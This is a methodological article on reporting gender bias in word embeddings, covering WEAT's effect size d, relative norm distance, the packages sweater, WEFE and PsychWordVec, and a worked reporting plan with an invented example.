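Another reason to report RND is that it reflects the size of an association, whereas d stays the same when every association score shrinks tenfold. The unstandardised association score also reflects size and doesn't have RND's offset.

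Garg and colleagues checked RND against employment figures. Their results support scoring individual words, but they don't favour RND over the association score, because their cosine version gave nearly the same results. Caliskan and colleagues' single-category scores also correlated strongly with employment. Researchers can't check the two-list d this way within one embedding, because it doesn't give each occupation its own score.

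### Reasons for choosing d

The effect size d doesn't depend on vector length, and neither does RND if the researcher first rescales every word vector to length 1, as RND's original definition requires.

The conventional labels of small, medium and large are unsafe for the WEAT effect size d because, unlike Cohen's d, it can't exceed 2. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* nevertheless repeats these labels, and Chan (2026) says in *Speedy Word Embedding Association Test and Extras Using R*, the manual for sweater, that researchers can interpret d in the same way as Cohen's d.

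A correlation is easier to interpret. Give each word in X the value 1 and each word in Y the value 0, then correlate these values with the association scores. If the lists have equal length and d uses the population standard deviation, the correlation is exactly

r = d / 2

In *sweater*, Chan (2022) repeated Caliskan and colleagues' comparison of mathematics and arts words and got d = 1.055. If this d uses the sample standard deviation, r is 0.545 and r-squared is 0.30, so list membership accounts for 30% of the variation in the sixteen association scores. The usual conversion from Cohen's d, r = d / √(d² + 4), doesn't apply because WEAT's standard deviation already includes the gap between the lists. It would give only 0.47.

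Even the correlation does not show the size of the gap between the mean association scores. In Chan's example, that gap is only 0.0249 (p = 0.017), but a reader who saw only d = 1.055 might imagine a much larger difference in cosine similarity.

#### A permutation test for RND

WEAT comes with a permutation test, but a researcher can run one for RND too. With two lists of neutral words, the researcher shuffles the words between the lists, as in WEAT, and recalculates the difference in average RND. With one list, the researcher can shuffle the gender words instead.

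The one-list test checks whether the division into words for men and words for women matters for these neutral words. It doesn't show that occupations are more gendered than the rest of the vocabulary. To test that, the researcher could calculate the average for many random lists of equally common words and compare the occupations' average with theirs.

#### Comparing d with published results

Because Caliskan and colleagues' tests have become standard, a researcher can compare a new value of d with published ones, but only if the word lists, their roles and the version of the standard deviation match. Chan's result agrees with the published 1.06 because it uses the same GloVe vectors and word lists. With a smaller set of GloVe vectors, *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* obtained 1.72 for the career and family test, compared with the published 1.81.

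Software can reverse the roles of the word lists, which can change d even when the vectors are identical. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) presents a Python package for measuring and reducing bias in language models. The paper's formula scores the gender words against the mathematics and arts words, while Caliskan and colleagues' test does the opposite.

When the word lists X and Y have different lengths, the sweater package adjusts the standard deviation for their sizes. According to the manual, this adjustment works poorly for short lists. If X and Y each have eight words and one word is missing from an embedding, the package therefore uses a different formula than it would for the complete lists.

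### What three packages calculate

sweater chooses a score from the number of lists unless the user specifies one. With one list of neutral words and two lists of gender words, it calculates RND. With a second list of neutral words, it calculates d.

The package adds up the RND scores of the words in a list. Suppose 76 occupations have an average RND of −0.02 and 25 adjectives have an average of −0.04. The totals are −1.52 and −1.00, so the occupations appear more biased, although their average is half as large. The package also returns each word's score, so users can calculate the average. Its RND function has no option for rescaling, so users should rescale the vectors before calling it.

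WEFE averages the scores, which makes lists of different lengths comparable. But its documentation misleadingly describes the default distance as "the difference of the normalized vectors", which suggests that the package rescales them to length 1. In the source code, the package does so only if the user sets `normalize=True`. The documentation lists the correct default for this option further down the same page.

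The package's example scores eight family words, including *home*, *children* and *wedding*, with the words for women as the first group and the words for men as the second. A positive RND therefore means that the family words are closer to the words for men, which reverses the convention in the earlier sections.

| Setting | Average for the family words | Which group the words are closer to |
|---|---|---|
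| Default: original lengths, Euclidean distance | +0.030 | Men |
| Unit length, Euclidean distance | −0.006 | Women |
| Unit length, cosine | +0.036 | Women |

Rescaling changes the direction of the result. The third row is also easy to misread, because WEFE's documentation calls this option "cosine distance" but the code subtracts cosine similarities. A larger similarity means the words are closer, so the sign means the opposite of what the documentation implies. A user who followed the documentation would wrongly conclude that the family words were closer to men.

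PsychWordVec offers RND as an alternative to single-category WEAT and calculates a p-value by default. It also returns each word's distances to the two groups, so the researcher can see which group's distance accounts for a change in RND. The output lists any words missing from the embedding. Researchers should report these, since a list of eight words that loses two may no longer represent the same idea.

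### Two ways to report more than one number

#### ML-EAT

*ML-EAT* (Wolfe, Hiniker and Howe, 2024) divides a WEAT result into three levels. The first is the usual effect size d for two lists of neutral words. The second is a separate effect size for each of those lists, which indicates whether the list leans toward men, women or neither. The third is the mean cosine between each neutral list and each gender list.

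The four jobs from the WEAT example show what the third level adds. In the second version below, every job's cosine similarities with the words for men are 0.20 higher than in the first.

| Version | Jobs | Mean cosine with words for men | Mean cosine with words for women | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | *engineer*, *mechanic* | 0.265 | 0.175 | 1.72 |
| Original | *nurse*, *librarian* | 0.175 | 0.265 | 1.72 |
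| Closer to men | *engineer*, *mechanic* | 0.465 | 0.175 | 1.72 |
| Closer to men | *nurse*, *librarian* | 0.375 | 0.265 | 1.72 |

In the original version, the two pairs of jobs lean in opposite directions. In the second, both lean toward men, which a reader could not tell from d alone.

The second level still uses standardised scores, so it can exaggerate a tiny lean. The mean cosines are the most useful addition because readers can calculate the unstandardised difference from them.

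#### A Bayesian model of individual cosines

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak extend their criticism of averaged cosines to Garg and colleagues' distances. Their model uses the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine, between each gender word and each of the other words. It sorts the other words into four kinds:

- words that a stereotype associates with the gender word's own group
- words that a stereotype associates with the other group
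- words about people that aren't part of either stereotype
- unrelated words, such as ordinary verbs and nouns.

The model estimates a mean distance for each kind, both overall and for each gender word. It assumes that the gender words' means vary around the overall mean, so estimates based on few observations move toward that mean, and noise in a short list is less likely to look like a real difference. The prior for each overall mean is a normal distribution centred on 1, the distance between perpendicular vectors, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The results are ranges that contain the mean with 89% probability, given the model and the data.

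In the Google News and GloVe vectors, gender words were about equally close to their own group's stereotyped words and the other group's. In a third embedding, trained on Reddit posts, gender words were at a distance of around 0.6 from both kinds of stereotyped word and around 0.9 from the two control lists.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak suggest that a researcher who needs one number should report the difference between a group's own stereotype and the control words about people. This difference is a poor choice for a study of bias between women and men. In the Reddit vectors, it would be about 0.3 even though neither gender was clearly closer to its own stereotype. The difference between the two kinds of stereotyped words measures that bias more directly.

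Part of the case against d relies on a doubtful simulation result. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak simulated random cosines for two eight-word lists with no bias, and report that about 38% of the samples gave a d at least as extreme as 1.27. For independent, normally distributed scores, the share should be below 1%. Their chart's axis also runs to 5, although d can't exceed 2, so the simulation probably didn't calculate d as defined.

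Their advice to use control words, longer lists and intervals doesn't depend on that simulation. But treating every cosine as a separate observation can also create false confidence. Yadav (2026) found this problem in *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data*, an audit of models that match people with jobs. An early version of the analysis pooled up to 290 million cosines between men's and women's biographies. It produced a p-value near zero for a difference of only 0.0046, because each biography appeared in thousands of pairs.

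The Bayesian model avoids part of this problem by giving each gender word its own means, but it doesn't do the same for the stereotyped words. If *caring* has an unusual vector, all its cosines with the gender words are unusual, and the model treats them as separate evidence, so the model's intervals may be too narrow. Averaging the cosines to get one score per word, as WEAT does, is a reasonable way to handle this dependence when the words on a list are the units of interest.

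### What studies from 2025 and 2026 report

FairLangProc implements WEAT as its measure of bias in a model's vectors, with an optional p-value. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* reports the effect size d and a p-value, and advises researchers to check whether the vectors point in some directions much more than others before using any score based on cosines. Correcting for this in GPT-2 changed d from −0.58 to 0.69 for mathematics and arts, and from −0.54 to 0.81 for science and arts. None of the four values was statistically significant, so a study that reported only whether d was significant would have missed both changes of sign.

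Other recent studies report plain differences in cosine similarity. Yadav rejected WEAT because its short word lists are a poor substitute for CVs and job descriptions. The corrected audit compares the average cosine similarity between men's and women's biographies in each of 28 professions, and treats a lower average as a sign of more bias. It calculates intervals by resampling the professions.

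Distillation, which trains one model to imitate another's output, lowered the average by 0.177, with a 95% interval from 0.167 to 0.187. But the difference was unstable, and in some cases changed sign, when Yadav subtracted the mean vector or removed the directions with the most variation. The interval reflects the choice of professions, so even a narrow one doesn't show that the result would hold if the researcher prepared the vectors differently.

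In *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026) scored 23,400 texts written by six language models. They built one average vector from sentences with stereotypically male words, such as *decisive*, and another from sentences with stereotypically female words, such as *empathetic*. A sentence's score is its cosine with the male average minus its cosine with the female average, and each text receives the score of its most extreme sentence.

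Kumar and colleagues also asked three people which of two texts was more stereotyped. People chose the text written with a personality description over the one without it in 66% of English pairs and 72% of Hindi pairs. This supports the finding about personality but is only indirect evidence for the score, because the percentages don't show how often the score and the people chose the same text.

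None of these studies uses RND. It is still used mainly with fixed word vectors, where a researcher may want to compare a result with those of Garg and colleagues or Bhatia and Bhatia.

### A reporting plan for occupations and traits

Suppose a researcher has trained word vectors on a newspaper and wants to study sixteen occupations and sixteen personality traits. Calculating d for occupations against traits would be an odd comparison, so before looking at any scores, the researcher divides the occupations into eight technical and eight caring jobs, and the traits into eight like *assertive* and eight like *gentle*.

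1. Rescale every word vector to length 1, then calculate the group vectors v_A and v_B. Report their lengths, and don't rescale them.
2. Calculate the association score and RND of every word, and publish them in a supplementary table.
3. For each pair of lists, report the difference between the mean association scores, with a 95% interval.
4. Add d, stating the version of the standard deviation, and the average RND of each list.
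5. Repeat the analysis with other gender words and other neutral words.

The results might look like this invented example. The men's group vector has a length of 0.707 and the women's a length of 0.678.

| Result | Occupations | Traits |
|---|---|---|
| Mean association score, first list | +0.060 (technical) | +0.020 (assertive) |
| Mean association score, second list | −0.040 (caring) | −0.010 (gentle) |
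| Difference, with 95% interval | 0.100 (0.054 to 0.146) | 0.030 (0.019 to 0.041) |
| d, sample version | 1.51 | 1.61 |
| Average RND, first list | −0.038 | 0.000 |
| Average RND, second list | +0.058 | +0.029 |
| Mean association score, all sixteen words | +0.010 | +0.005 |
| Average RND, all sixteen words | +0.010 | +0.014 |

The gap is more than three times as large for occupations, but d is slightly higher for traits because the traits vary less within each list. The researcher can report that gender separates the two kinds of trait slightly more cleanly, but that the two kinds of occupation are much further apart. If the researcher reported only d, the newspaper would seem to stereotype traits more strongly than occupations.

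Taken together, the sixteen occupations lean slightly toward men by the association score and slightly toward women by RND. The two metrics disagree because of the offset created by the men's longer group vector. The researcher should report the full list as roughly neutral, and not pick the sign that fits the hypothesis.

The intervals in the table come from the standard formula for comparing two means and account only for uncertainty from the choice of neutral words. A better method is to resample both the neutral words within each list and the gender pairs, then recalculate the difference, and repeat this a few thousand times. Resampling the gender words as pairs, such as *he* with *she*, keeps the male and female lists balanced.

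Resampling can't show the effect of words that were never on the lists. For the fifth step, the researcher might replace the pronouns with family words, use a published set of traits, and leave out ambiguous jobs. The paper should report the lowest and highest differences from these versions. If the difference for traits ranged from −0.010 to 0.050, its direction would be uncertain even though the original interval excludes zero.

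Scoring a random sample of equally common words in the same way gives a baseline for judging whether +0.010 is unusual. Several training runs would show how much the results vary by chance. For a study of change over time, the researcher should repeat the table for each period and plot the unstandardised difference instead of d.

A researcher could report the main result for occupations in two sentences: "With unit-length vectors, the mean association with men was 0.100 higher for technical jobs than for caring jobs (95% interval 0.054 to 0.146; d = 1.51, sample standard deviation). Average RND was −0.038 for technical jobs and +0.058 for caring jobs, where positive means closer to women."
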